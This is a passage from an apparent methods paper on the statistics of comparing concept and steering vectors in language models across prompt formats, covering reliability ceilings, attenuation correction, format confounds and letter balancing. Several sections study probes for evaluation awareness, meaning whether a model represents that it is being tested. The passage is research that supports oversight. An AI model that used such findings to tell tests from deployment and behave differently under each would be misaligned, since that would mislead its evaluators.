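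Quantisation can make the vector noisier, so the split-half cosine of the original model is not a sufficient reference. Quantisation changes each hidden state by an amount that varies from prompt to prompt. The part of the change common to all prompts cancels in a difference of means, but the part that varies adds error to the quantised model's vector. Varshney therefore measured a split-half cosine within each quantised model. At 4 bits, the cosine with the original direction was 0.965, while the 4-bit model's own split-half cosine was 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005 over splits. The gap was about three standard deviations, and Varshney concluded that the direction had rotated. At 8 bits, the cosine with the original direction was 0.9999, and the direction had not detectably moved.

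The test was conservative for two reasons. Both directions came from the same prompts, so they shared much of their sampling error. The split-half cosine was also computed between vectors built from half as many prompts as the vectors being compared.

Multiple-choice prompts contain wrong options that vary from prompt to prompt, which can add variation that open-ended prompts don't have. A split-half cosine of 0.95 for the open-ended vector therefore doesn't show that the multiple-choice vector is equally reliable.

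ρ can also vary by layer. Between layers 12 and 16 of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, it rose by a factor of almost 1.9. The same proportional rise in the weak contrast would lift the cosine between two full samples from 0.13 to 0.35, even if the true directions matched no better. Differences between layers in a plot of raw cosines can therefore partly reflect differences in reliability.

### Correcting for attenuation

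If the errors in the two formats are independent, sampling noise shrinks the cosine by a predictable factor:

$$E[\cos(\hat{\mathbf{u}},\hat{\mathbf{v}})] \approx \cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})\,\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}$$

Here **u** and **v** are the true vectors for formats A and B, the hats mark estimates, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reliabilities, meaning the expected cosines between two independent full-sample estimates in the same format. Charles Spearman introduced the corresponding correction for correlations in 1904, under the name correction for attenuation. For concept vectors, it takes four steps:

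1. In each format, split the items into two random halves, compute a vector from each half and take the cosine. Repeat this over many splits and average the results to get *c*.
2. Convert *c* to the reliability of the full sample with the Spearman–Brown formula, *r* = 2*c*/(1 + *c*). This turns 1/(1 + 4/κ) into 1/(1 + 2/κ).
3. Calculate the ceiling, √(*r*_A *r*_B), which is the cosine to expect if the true directions were identical.
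4. Divide the raw cosine by the ceiling, and report the result beside the raw cosine, both split-half cosines, *n* and *d*.

The same raw cosine can lead to quite different conclusions, as in these two invented cases:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine between formats | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Split-half cosine, open-ended | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Split-half cosine, multiple-choice | 0.98 | 0.12 |
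| Ceiling | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Corrected cosine | 0.09 | 0.29 |

In case 1, sampling noise explains almost none of the gap between 0.09 and 1. In case 2, it explains much of the gap, though the corrected cosine is still well below 1.

Neuroscientists use the split-half method to estimate how well any model could predict noisy brain recordings. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) give this ceiling as √*r*, where *r* is the split-half reliability, because the recording is noisy but the model's prediction is not. They note that *r* itself is commonly mistaken for the highest achievable correlation. Two concept vectors are both noisy, so the ceiling on their cosine is √(*r*_A *r*_B). The standard estimators underestimated the true ceiling in some settings, and with concept vectors an underestimate would make the corrected cosine too high.

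Pooling prompts is better than averaging cosines. Caplette and Lippé (2026) point out in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* that correlations shrink towards 0 as noise increases, so averaging many noisy correlations reduces their variance but not their bias. In the weak contrast, averaging the cosines from ten batches of 50 prompts per class would give 0.13, while pooling the batches would give 0.60.

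Function vectors need an extra step because their constant part can produce a split-half cosine near 1 even if the part due to the concept is mostly noise. If each format's mean is subtracted before splitting, the split-half cosine measures the reliability of what remains. The attention heads should stay fixed across the splits, unless the aim is to include the uncertainty in choosing them.

Splitting items also leaves the template unchanged, and rewording a prompt can move a direction far more than resampling its items does. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) offers a rule for deciding which kinds of variation to average over. If the reported result names a setting, as "two-shot accuracy" does, that setting is part of the question and needs a separate analysis. Variation in a setting counts as noise if the result does not name the setting and any version of it could stand in for another.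 By this rule, a claim about one specific template needs only that template, while a claim about multiple-choice prompts in general needs several multiple-choice templates, with different ones in each half.

### When the correction fails

Spearman's correction divides by a number computed from the estimated reliabilities, so its results can be far off when that number is small and uncertain. Li and Ni computed two measures of how hard each image in a standard dataset is to learn, and correlated them within each of 100 classes of about 500 images. Some of the estimated reliabilities were near or below zero. The corrected correlations were above 1 in magnitude in 70 of the 100 classes, and the largest was about 24,000. They also proved that the correction's mean squared error can be infinite even when the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate training runs.

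Truncating the results at 1 and −1 doesn't solve the problem. In a simulation with a reliability of 0.2, the truncated correlations had a mean squared error of 0.52, compared with 0.12 for the uncorrected ones. Li and Ni first test whether each reliability is significantly above zero. If either test fails, they report the raw correlation and say that they declined to correct it. If both pass, they divide by upper confidence bounds on the reliabilities, which makes the correction smaller. With 50 simulated units, this rule left the correlation uncorrected in 87% of runs, but with 500 it cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048.

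For concept vectors, the number of dimensions plays a similar role to the number of units. When noise dominates, the split-half cosine from a single split has a standard deviation of about 1/√*d*, or 1/√*d*_eff if the variance is concentrated in a few directions. Varshney's simulations fit this, with standard deviations of 0.12 in 64 dimensions and 0.014 in 4,096. Averaging over many splits removes at most about half of the variance, because every split uses the same prompts.

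A split-half cosine of 0.07 is usable if the effective dimension is 4,096, because it is then more than four standard deviations above zero. If the effective dimension is 50, it is only half a standard deviation above zero, so any correction based on it is meaningless and more prompts are needed.

Because a true cosine cannot exceed 1, a corrected cosine well above 1 means that either the reliability estimates are too uncertain or the errors in the two formats are not independent.

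### Shared items

The errors in the two vectors are often not independent, because researchers tend to use the same items in both formats. If "hairy → bald" appears in both an open-ended prompt and a multiple-choice prompt, features specific to those two words can enter both vectors. This raises the cosine even if the formats share nothing specific to antonyms.

When the true vectors are orthogonal, the expected cosine is about

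$$\rho_e\sqrt{(1-r_A)(1-r_B)}$$

where $\rho_e$ is the correlation between the errors. Sharing items hardly matters when both reliabilities are near 1, but it can dominate when they are low. In the weak contrast, each reliability is 0.13. With an error correlation of 0.28, two orthogonal directions would have an expected cosine of 0.24, higher than the 0.13 expected for identical directions measured on separate items. The figure of 0.28 is only illustrative here. It is the correlation that Li and Ni found between the errors of their two difficulty measures when both came from the same training run.

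Correlated errors can also lower the measured similarity. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) shows that noise from the same trial can make two systems look more or less alike than they are. Similarly, the split-half cosine within one format can fall if a correctly paired prompt is in one half and its scrambled version is in the other, because the peculiarities they share enter the two vectors with opposite signs. Keeping both versions in the same half avoids this.

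The safest design splits the items once and uses the same split in both formats. Let **u**₁ and **v**₁ be the open-ended and multiple-choice vectors from the first half of the items, and **u**₂ and **v**₂ those from the second half. Then

$$\frac{\tfrac12\left[\cos(\mathbf{u}_1,\mathbf{v}_2)+\cos(\mathbf{u}_2,\mathbf{v}_1)\right]}{\sqrt{\cos(\mathbf{u}_1,\mathbf{u}_2)\,\cos(\mathbf{v}_1,\mathbf{v}_2)}}$$

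never compares two vectors built from the same items. All four vectors come from half-samples, so the Spearman–Brown step is unnecessary. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) uses a correction of this kind, and lists the assumption behind it: the noise must be uncorrelated with the signal and with the other noise.

### The dot product as an unbiased estimate

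Noise biases the cosine only through the lengths in its denominator. The numerator has no such bias if the two vectors come from disjoint items. Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016), in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, write each estimate as the true vector plus independent error and expand the product:

$$\hat{\mathbf{u}}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{v}} = \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{e}_v + \mathbf{e}_u\cdot\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{e}_u\cdot\mathbf{e}_v$$

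The last three terms average to zero, so the expected value is **u** · **v**. When the shared and format-specific components are at right angles, this is the squared length of the shared component. The variance is

$$\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert^2\sigma_v^2 + \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2\sigma_u^2 + d\,\sigma_u^2\sigma_v^2$$

where $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$ are the error variances of the two vectors in each dimension, which the formula assumes to be independent across dimensions.

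In the weak contrast, with σ set to 1, the true squared length is 25. Two independent estimates of the same direction would have an average dot product of 25, with a standard deviation of about 2.9. But the squared length of each estimate would average 189, and dividing 25 by 189 gives the misleading cosine of 0.13. The dot product is no better than the cosine at detecting a shared component, but its expected value doesn't depend on the number of prompts.

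The same method works within a format. The dot product of the vectors from two halves of the data estimates the true squared length, whereas the squared length of a single estimated vector is too large on average. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* warns that when conditions differ in noise, this bias varies between comparisons and can create structure that is not in the representations.

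Reporting three dot products, one between formats and one within each, avoids the unstable division and keeps information that the cosine discards. Suppose the estimates are 5 between formats, 25 within the open-ended format and 200 within the multiple-choice format. The cosine is 0.07, but if the shared and format-specific components are all at right angles, the shared component makes up a fifth of the open-ended vector's squared length and only 2.5% of the multiple-choice vector's. The cosine would be low largely because the multiple-choice vector has a large format-specific component. An estimate can be negative when the true value is near zero. Averages should include negative estimates unchanged, because replacing them with zero would reintroduce a bias.

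### Reliability ceilings in two published studies

In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four models to classify patients' risk of diabetes as high or low. The prompts stated how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or the reverse. They computed one difference-of-means vector for changing a missed case from 2 to 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and another for changing a false alarm from 2 to 20 times as bad as a missed case. If a model represents the severity of the two errors as opposing considerations, the vectors should point in opposite directions. They compared the cosine between the vectors with a split-half ceiling from two groups of patients, and plotted the chance band of ±1/√*d*.

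In Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine stayed close to the ceiling for the first 30 layers and then fell to about 0.8. This supports the view that the early layers mostly represented the size of the number, regardless of which error it applied to. The ceiling is somewhat too easy to reach, because it was computed from half-samples, apparently without the Spearman–Brown correction, and because the two vectors being compared came from the same patients, while the halves came from different patients.

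In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) corrected correlations between whole tables of cosines, rather than individual cosines, for sampling noise. For each of 14 models, the study fitted a truth direction to each of 33 categories of fact, such as a person's mother tongue, and tabulated the cosines between categories. It then correlated these tables between models. Rebuilding each table with four different samples of sentences gave reliabilities of 0.76 to 0.92 for the categories that a model knew well enough. The Spearman–Brown step was unnecessary because every sample was full-sized. After division by √(*r*_A *r*_B), the correlation averaged 0.80 over 91 pairs of models.

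Vicidomini reports corrected values next to raw ones and treats a corrected value above 1 as a sign that the assumptions are wrong. The study also found that using the same sentences raised the agreement by 0.035, with a standard error of 0.016, for the two models with the most reliable tables.

Reliability depended heavily on what the models had learned. For OLMo-2-1B, it was 0.59 over all 33 categories but 0.91 over the 13 where the truth direction separated true from false statements reasonably well. A concept vector could likewise be less reliable in a format where the model often fails the task, so the model's accuracy in each format is worth reporting alongside the split-half cosines.

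## How format, position and answer tokens enter a concept vector

Collecting more prompts reduces sampling noise but not the systematic differences between formats. If every multiple-choice prompt ends in an opening bracket, an average over a thousand of them still contains the full effect of the bracket. Whether that effect reaches the concept vector depends on what researchers subtract from the average.

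### An additive model of a hidden state

We can write the hidden state for prompt *i*, with concept *c* and format *f*, as a sum of five terms:

$$\mathbf{h}_{cfi} = \mathbf{m} + \mathbf{a}_c + \mathbf{b}_f + \mathbf{g}_{cf} + \mathbf{e}_{cfi}$$

- **m** is the overall mean across concepts and formats.
- $\mathbf{a}_c$ is the concept term, the average effect of the concept across formats.
- $\mathbf{b}_f$ is the format term, the average effect of the format across concepts.
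- $\mathbf{g}_{cf}$ is the interaction, which covers anything peculiar to this concept in this format.
- $\mathbf{e}_{cfi}$ is noise, the variation from prompt to prompt.

This decomposition comes from the analysis of variance. It holds for any set of hidden states, because the interaction includes whatever the concept and format terms leave out. The length of each term has to be measured. The interaction would be zero if a model added the same "antonym" vector in every format, and large if it used unrelated directions for antonyms in free answers and lettered answers.

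The averages here are over a wide population of formats. A typical study samples only two, so averaging the open-ended and multiple-choice vectors doesn't isolate the shared component. In the three-dimensional example from the first section, the average of (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) is (1, 1.5, 1.5). The shared component contributes only 1 to this average's squared length of 5.5.

### What remains after each kind of subtraction

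With enough prompts, the noise averages out. The table shows what remains of the other terms, where 0 denotes prompts without the concept.

| Construction | What remains |
|---|---|
| Mean hidden state for concept *c* in format *f* | $\mathbf{m} + \mathbf{a}_c + \mathbf{b}_f + \mathbf{g}_{cf}$ |
| Prompts with the concept in format *f*, minus prompts without it in format *f′* | $(\mathbf{a}_c - \mathbf{a}_0) + (\mathbf{b}_f - \mathbf{b}_{f'}) + (\mathbf{g}_{cf} - \mathbf{g}_{0f'})$ |
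| Prompts with the concept minus prompts without it, both in format *f* | $(\mathbf{a}_c - \mathbf{a}_0) + (\mathbf{g}_{cf} - \mathbf{g}_{0f})$ |

A plain mean and a function vector both keep the whole format term. The function vector keeps it because it is a sum of average attention head outputs, which have the same five terms as hidden states.

A contrast between prompts in different formats removes only what the two formats have in common. Suppose we subtract bare prompts from prompts with worked examples, and both sets are in English and use the same question layout. The effects of language and layout cancel, but the effect of having examples in the prompt remains.

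The worst case is a design in which concept and format always change together. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes probes meant to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. The examples of each type came from different datasets, one with two options per question and the others with four. The paper concludes that the input format alone was enough to separate the types perfectly. It also warns that regressing out the dataset can remove real signal along with the format, because the dataset labels explain nearly all the variance.

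A contrast within one format cancels the format term exactly. Scherbakov and colleagues relied on this when they compared prompt templates. Two of their five templates put a description that names both the concept and its opposite before the story. The description is the same on both sides of the contrast, so its constant effect cancels, but its interaction with the concept remains. For Qwen3-8B, the average cosine between vectors from bare stories and vectors from the most heavily wrapped stories was 0.918. Sampling noise explains little of the shortfall from 1, because vectors from two halves of the stories had a cosine of over 0.99. If the interactions in the two templates are orthogonal to each other and to the shared component, a cosine of 0.918 means each is about 0.3 times as long as the shared component.

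A contrast within one format also leaves confounds in the vector, which are properties that accompany the concept in the prompts without being part of it. If prompts with the concept are longer than prompts without it, the vector partly represents length. A confound that occurs in every format is part of the concept term, so subtracting format averages will not reveal it.

### Misleading cosines in both directions

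The formula in the first section assumed format-specific components of equal length. If their lengths are $f_1$ and $f_2$, *s* is the length of everything the two vectors share, and all components are still at right angles, then

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{(s^2+f_1^2)(s^2+f_2^2)}}$$

| Shared concept | Shared confound | Open-ended only | Multiple-choice only | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
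| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |

The first row repeats the three-dimensional example. The cosine is also 0.10 when the format-specific lengths are 1 and 7, so we can't tell from the cosine whether both vectors have a large format-specific component or mainly one does.

Suppose that, in the first row, each component of length 3 was mostly an additive format term, and only 0.5 was interaction. Subtracting prompts without the concept within each format would remove the additive term and raise the cosine to 1/1.25, or 0.80, without changing the model or its representation of the concept.

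A high cosine can be equally misleading. Suppose the two vectors share a confound of length 2 but no concept component, and each also has a format-specific component of length 1. If these components are all orthogonal, the cosine is 4/5, again 0.80, and the format-specific components could even be two unrelated representations of the concept. One such confound is the component for "these examples follow a rule", which remains in every concept vector extracted by contrast with randomly paired words.

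Shared templates can have this effect in practice. *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to generate steering vectors from a description of the desired behaviour. In a version that also received the prompt to be steered, vectors for different concepts resembled each other, which Sun and colleagues attributed to shared prompt templates and linguistic structure. The resemblance was much weaker in the version that received only the description. The decomposition above doesn't strictly apply to these vectors, because a trained network generated them, but a template common to two sets of prompts can raise the cosine between averages in the same way.

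### Position

A hidden state contains information about the token at its own position. Some of the prompts that Opiełka and colleagues used end in a colon and others end in a bracket, so the difference between these tokens enters the format term. This difference stays in a function vector but cancels in a contrast within one format.

Position also determines which stage of the task the model has reached, and subtraction can't correct for that. At the colon, the model is about to produce an antonym, while at the bracket it is about to produce a letter and may have already matched the words while processing the options. If so, the concept could be represented strongly at the colon and only weakly at the bracket, which would be an interaction between concept and position. A low cosine between the two vectors would then accurately describe those two positions but be weak evidence about the rest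 of the prompt.

Gao and colleagues measured how much position matters when the contrast stays the same. In four models, they used their prompts about social norms to extract two vectors from the same layer, one at the end of the situation description and one just before the answer, after the question and options. Across 12 combinations of model and contrast, the cosine between the two vectors ranged from 0.028 to 0.178. The lowest value is within two standard deviations of zero for random directions in these models. Moving the extraction point within one format can therefore produce a cosine as low as one would expect from changing the format.

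The vector from just before the answer also shifted the probabilities of the original answer letters by 0.218, compared with 0.004 for the vector from the end of the description. But the vector from the end of the description was no better at steering towards the meaning. Its effect on the intended labels was 0.007, compared with 0.017 for the other vector. A vector from an earlier position avoids the answer letters, but it may also miss the concept or represent it in a form that does not steer the model from that position.

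Averaging over many tokens keeps a concept vector from depending on a single final token. This probably contributes to the high cosines that Scherbakov and colleagues found, since the story's tokens are the same in all their templates. The tokens can't match this closely when one format has options and the other doesn't.

### Answer tokens

A hidden state at the last token also contains information about the token the model will produce next. Averaging these states over many open-ended prompts therefore gives a vector that includes directions that raise the probability of words. With multiple-choice prompts, the average includes directions that raise the probability of letters and other tokens typical of lettered answers.

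Researchers can see these directions by adding function vectors to a different prompt. Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed antonym examples with English–French translations and ended with "salty". The open-ended antonym vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The multiple-choice antonym vector raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, and no antonym was among the five tokens that gained most. A vector from open-ended French prompts favoured the beginnings of French words, so the language of the prompt also enters the vector.

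A contrast within one format cancels the general tendency to answer with a letter, but it may not cancel the specific answers. Open-ended antonym prompts lead the model to predict antonyms of the query, while prompts with random pairs don't. The open-ended difference therefore includes directions that favour antonyms. The multiple-choice difference is less likely to include those directions, because the next token is a letter either way. This format-specific component is part of how the model carries out the task, so better sampling would not remove it.

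The answer token's influence also depends on the layer. Gao and colleagues compared steering vectors from four depths, rescaled to the same length. The effect on the original answer letters was 0.065 halfway through the model, 0.215 at three-quarters depth and 0.160 at seven-eighths. A comparison of vectors from late layers is therefore more likely to reflect answer tokens.

They also computed, at three-quarters of the model's depth, the direction that most increases the score of one letter relative to another. Its average cosine with the steering vector was 0.329. Steering with this direction alone, at the same length, affected the letters nearly twice as much as the steering vector did. The steering vector, which was built to represent social norms, therefore contained a substantial component along an answer-token direction.

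### Balancing the letters

The influence of particular letters is the easiest of these problems to fix. It has been a concern since the early work on contrastive activation addition. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, ended one copy of each question with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and another copy with the opposite letter, and averaged the differences between the two. They reasoned that varying only the answer would isolate the behaviour and cancel other variables. The subtraction does cancel everything that depends only on the question, but the letter still differs between the two copies. Suppose that the letters A and B contribute $\boldsymbol{\ell}_A$ and $\boldsymbol{\ell}_B$ to the hidden state, that the behaviour contributes a difference **c**, and that A is the positive answer in a share *p*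 of the questions. Then

$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{c} + (2p-1)(\boldsymbol{\ell}_A - \boldsymbol{\ell}_B)$$

The vector contains the full difference between A and B if A is always the positive answer, but the difference cancels if A is positive in exactly half of the questions. Panickssery and colleagues reported that they could always separate the hidden states by letter, but separation by behaviour appeared about a third of the way through the layers. In early layers, an unbalanced set of questions could therefore produce a vector made up mostly of the letter difference.

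Imbalance in the answer letters can reverse the sign of the cosine. Suppose **c** has length 1 and the letter difference has length 2 and is orthogonal to **c**. If one dataset always puts the positive answer at A and another always puts it at B, their vectors have the same concept component but opposite letter components, so their cosine is (1 − 4)/(1 + 4), or −0.60. If the letters were balanced in each dataset, the letter components would cancel and the cosine would be 1.

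Assigning letters at random balances them only approximately. With *N* questions, 2*p* − 1 has a standard deviation of 1/√*N*. The smallest set that Panickssery and colleagues used to build a vector had 290 questions, which would give a standard deviation of 0.059 under random assignment. If the letter difference were ten times as long as **c**, the part of it left in the vector would typically be more than half as long as **c**. Using each letter equally often removes this remainder without requiring more questions.

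With three options, full balance requires all six assignments of labels to letters. Gao and colleagues used only one assignment for their original vector, but they also extracted a vector under each of the six and averaged them. The average vector was about 0.75 times as long as a typical single vector. Squaring that ratio gives 0.56, so about 44% of a single vector's squared length depended on which letter stood for which label.

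The balanced vector, rescaled to the original length, followed the meaning more than the letter in three of the four models, compared with only one for the original vector. It was weaker than the original when the original letters were the answers, but stronger when the model had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected". This makes it a better candidate for comparison with a vector from open-ended prompts.

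Balancing cancels the differences between letters but not the average effect of answering with a letter, which belongs to the format term. For example, Opiełka and colleagues placed the correct option at random, and their multiple-choice antonym vector raised the probability of "A" by only 1 percentage point, compared with 53 for the opening bracket that appeared in every prompt. The worked audit uses a variant that asks for the option's text instead of its letter, which changes the answer token but keeps the options.

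The other effect is an interaction between the letter and the behaviour. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomised both which letter and which of "Yes" and "No" was the positive answer in 40 datasets. Despite this balancing, steering still worked better towards some answers than others. It was easier when the positive answer was B in a dataset about accepting correction, and when it was A in one about self-awareness. In several datasets, the vector pushed almost half of the inputs the wrong way. Tan and colleagues measured the model's response to the vector, so the bias may arise in later layers rather than in the vector itself.

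### Prompt length, examples and options

The multiple-choice antonym prompt also gives the model fewer demonstrations of the relation and more unrelated words to process than the open-ended one. The multiple-choice example contains 20 content words, 12 of which are wrong options, while the open-ended example contains 11.

Fewer examples may weaken the shared concept component in one format. A vector's length doesn't affect the cosine, but the relative sizes of its components do. Suppose the shared and format-specific components all have length 1 in both formats, which gives a cosine of 0.50. If the shared component shrinks to 0.6 in the multiple-choice vector and nothing else changes, the cosine drops to 0.36. The concept's direction is the same in both formats, so the drop reflects only how strongly each prompt evokes the concept. Using the same number of examples in both formats is a sensible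 precaution, though it doesn't guarantee equal strength.

Prompt length can lower or raise the cosine. If multiple-choice prompts are longer than open-ended ones, a constant effect of length is part of the format term and lowers the cosine between plain means. If prompts with the concept are longer than prompts without it in both formats, length is a shared confound and raises the cosine between difference-of-means vectors. Shuffling the answers among the same examples avoids this confound because the words stay the same. Comparing prompts with examples to bare prompts makes the problem worse, because the presence of examples can be a shared confound and their layout depends on the format.

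The number of options also matters, because prompts with two options and prompts with four can differ in the probability of guessing correctly and in which letters are likely. Prompts with and without the concept should therefore have the same number of options. Two multiple-choice templates with different numbers of options count as different formats when their vectors are compared.

### Thirty-six directions for one concept

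The wording around a task can change a concept vector as much as the task's layout can. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measures this effect for evaluation awareness, the extent to which a model represents that someone is testing it. Researchers often look for evaluation awareness with a difference of means between prompts that announce a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use. They have to choose the wording of both, and published scores don't show how much that choice matters.

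Noël wrote six texts that frame a prompt as an evaluation and six that frame it as deployment. One evaluation text describes a trial monitored by an oversight team. The deployment texts describe settings such as a private everyday chat and an application that calls the model through a production interface. Noël placed byte-identical task text inside every framing and paired each evaluation framing with each deployment framing, which gave 36 directions for each of ten models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and SmolLM2 families.

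When two directions were computed from the same pair of framings but separate halves of the tasks, their cosine was 0.9995. Directions from different pairs of framings had an average cosine of only 0.375, an angle of about 68 degrees. Judged by its split-half cosine over tasks, a direction would therefore have looked almost perfectly reliable, even though another reasonable choice of wording would have produced a very different one.

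The additive model explains this pattern. If $\mathbf{b}_i$ is the effect of evaluation framing *i*, $\mathbf{b}'_j$ is the effect of deployment framing *j*, and **a** is what all pairs have in common, then the direction is approximately

$$\mathbf{v}_{ij} \approx \mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_i - \mathbf{b}'_j$$

The task text is the same on both sides, so its additive effect cancels, while the effects of the different framings remain. Noël found that 27.3% of the variance in the directions was common to all pairs of framings, 39.9% was specific to the evaluation framing and 31.5% was specific to the deployment framing, which leaves about 1% for everything else.

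These shares also show that the average cosine of 0.375 overstates how similar the directions are, because some pairs share a framing. Each direction can be compared with 35 others, of which five use the same evaluation framing and five use the same deployment framing. The shares imply a cosine of about 0.67 for pairs with the same evaluation framing, about 0.59 for pairs with the same deployment framing, and about 0.27 for the 25 pairs with no framing in common. Averaged over all 35 pairs, these give the measured value of 0.375. Someone comparing two studies that chose their wording independently should expect a cosine closer to 0.27.

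Noël averaged over all prompt tokens, so long framings could have dominated because they contributed many tokens. Repeating the analysis with only the last token gave cosines of 0.984 within a pair of framings and 0.352 across pairs, so the result doesn't depend on averaging over tokens.

A framing's direction computed from a single task had a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction computed from the full set. More tasks could hardly improve this, because the framing had nearly the same effect on every task. In another study's published prompts, whose surface form varied from item to item, the single-item cosine was only 0.138, although the split-half cosine was 0.931. High stability from very few items is thus a property of the fixed-wording design, and it may indicate that the fixed wording makes up most of the vector.

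The choice of framing also affected conclusions about model size. Noël scored each direction by how well it separated test-like prompts from real user requests, then correlated the scores with size across four Qwen2.5 models. With the monitored-trial framing held fixed, the correlation was +0.94 when the deployment text described an agent in the middle of a job, −0.02 when it described a production interface, and −0.82 when it described an everyday chat. Over all 36 pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, a range that includes the values of opposite sign reported by two earlier studies. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the slopes for the 36 pairs were similar when Noël estimated them from separate halves of the scoring prompts, so they were not just noise.

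Adding framings would make comparisons between models much more reliable than adding test prompts would. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. On a scale where 1 is perfectly reliable, a comparison using one framing pair and one sample of prompts scored 0.018. Unlimited prompts would raise this to only 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541.

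The 27.3% that all directions share may include something other than evaluation awareness, such as vocabulary that recurs across the evaluation texts. A classifier that used only word counts separated the two classes of scoring prompts almost perfectly, so those prompts had this kind of confound too. The framing-specific shares are equally hard to interpret. A monitored trial and a public leaderboard are different kinds of test, so a model could reasonably represent them differently, but the design cannot separate this difference in meaning from the difference in wording.

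## Removing format components before comparing vectors

A prompt's format affects a concept vector through the final token, the answer tokens and the wording around the task. The best way to reduce this effect before computing a cosine is to design the prompts so that format effects cancel, because the vectors then need no correction. The next best is to subtract each format's mean vector, taken over many concepts. Projecting out estimated format directions is the last choice, because it can also remove part of the concept.

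### Crossing concept and format

A fully crossed design has prompts with and without the concept in every format, in equal numbers and built from the same items. Two formats give four cells, each with its own mean hidden state:

| | Open-ended | Multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|
| With the concept | $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{1O}$ | $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{1M}$ |
| Without the concept | $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{0O}$ | $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{0M}$ |

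The concept vectors are the differences within each column, $\mathbf{u} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{1O} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{0O}$ and $\mathbf{v} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{1M} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{0M}$. Additive format effects cancel in each difference, so $\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{v}$ is the interaction between concept and format.

The hidden states should also come from the same token in both formats. One way to do this is to end every prompt with the same text, such as "Answer:". Another is to take them from a passage that both formats contain, as Scherbakov and colleagues did with their stories. The format then has to be apparent before the passage, because a hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones. If the answer options come after the passage and nothing earlier hints at them, the two vectors will match trivially.

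Balancing the answer letters completes the design. The balance should hold separately among prompts with the concept and among prompts without it.

### A 2 × 2 study of evaluation awareness

Devbunova used a crossed design to test whether probes for evaluation awareness detect that a prompt is a test or that it is formatted like one. The benchmark-format tests came from three public benchmarks, and the ordinary chat messages came from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations. The conversational tests were opening turns from the dialogue benchmark MuTual, and another language model rewrote ShareGPT messages as benchmark questions to complete the design.

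The original chat messages had a median length of 113 characters, compared with 248 for the benchmark questions. Devbunova therefore sampled chats to match the benchmark lengths, which left 1,076 prompts in each of these two cells. The probes were logistic regressions on the last token's hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the share of prompts that each layer-24 probe labelled as tests.

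| Prompts | Probe trained on benchmark tests and ordinary chats | Probe trained on all four cells |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in conversational format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use in conversational format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary use in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe followed the layout in every cell, misclassifying 94.3–94.6% of rewritten chats at all five layers reported. Rewriting chats in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was not simply responding to formal language. Early layout rewrites sometimes included an answer, and the probe labelled only 55–70% of them as tests. After Devbunova removed the answers, the figure rose to 94–95%.

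The second probe's success is harder to interpret, because each cell has its own source or its own processing. A linear classifier can usually divide four distinct clusters in thousands of dimensions into any two pairs. One could check for this by training a probe on the meaningless diagonal grouping, with benchmark tests and ordinary chats in one class and the remaining two cells in the other. If context and format only added their effects, the four cell means would form a parallelogram, and no linear classifier could separate the diagonal pairs. A diagonal probe that worked well would indicate that the cells differ in other ways, which the second probe could also have used.

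### Subtracting each format's mean

Function vectors keep the format term even in a crossed design. If vectors for *K* concepts are available in each format, centring removes what they have in common:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{v}}_{cf} = \mathbf{v}_{cf} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{v}_{kf}$$

In the additive model of the previous section, centring the concept vectors within each format removes the overall mean, the format term and the interaction averaged over all *K* concepts. Each vector keeps its concept's difference from the average concept and the interaction specific to that concept. Centring can also help with difference-of-means vectors, because it removes components that every concept vector in a format may share, such as "these examples follow a rule".

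*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) applies this method to languages in place of formats. It subtracts each language's mean vector from the concept vectors in that language. It then compares the result with a null that permutes the concept labels within each language, and with the cruder method of subtracting one grand mean from all the vectors.

Centring needs a reasonable number of concepts. With only two, the centred vectors in each format are exact opposites, so all the cosines between formats have the same size and differ only in sign. With more concepts, the centred vectors still add up to zero, which pushes the cosines between different concepts below zero. For example, if six concepts have centred vectors of equal length, and the cosine between the same concept in two formats averages 0.5, then the cosine between different concepts across those formats must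 average −0.1. Leaving a concept out of its own mean doesn't help, because it only changes the length of the centred vector.

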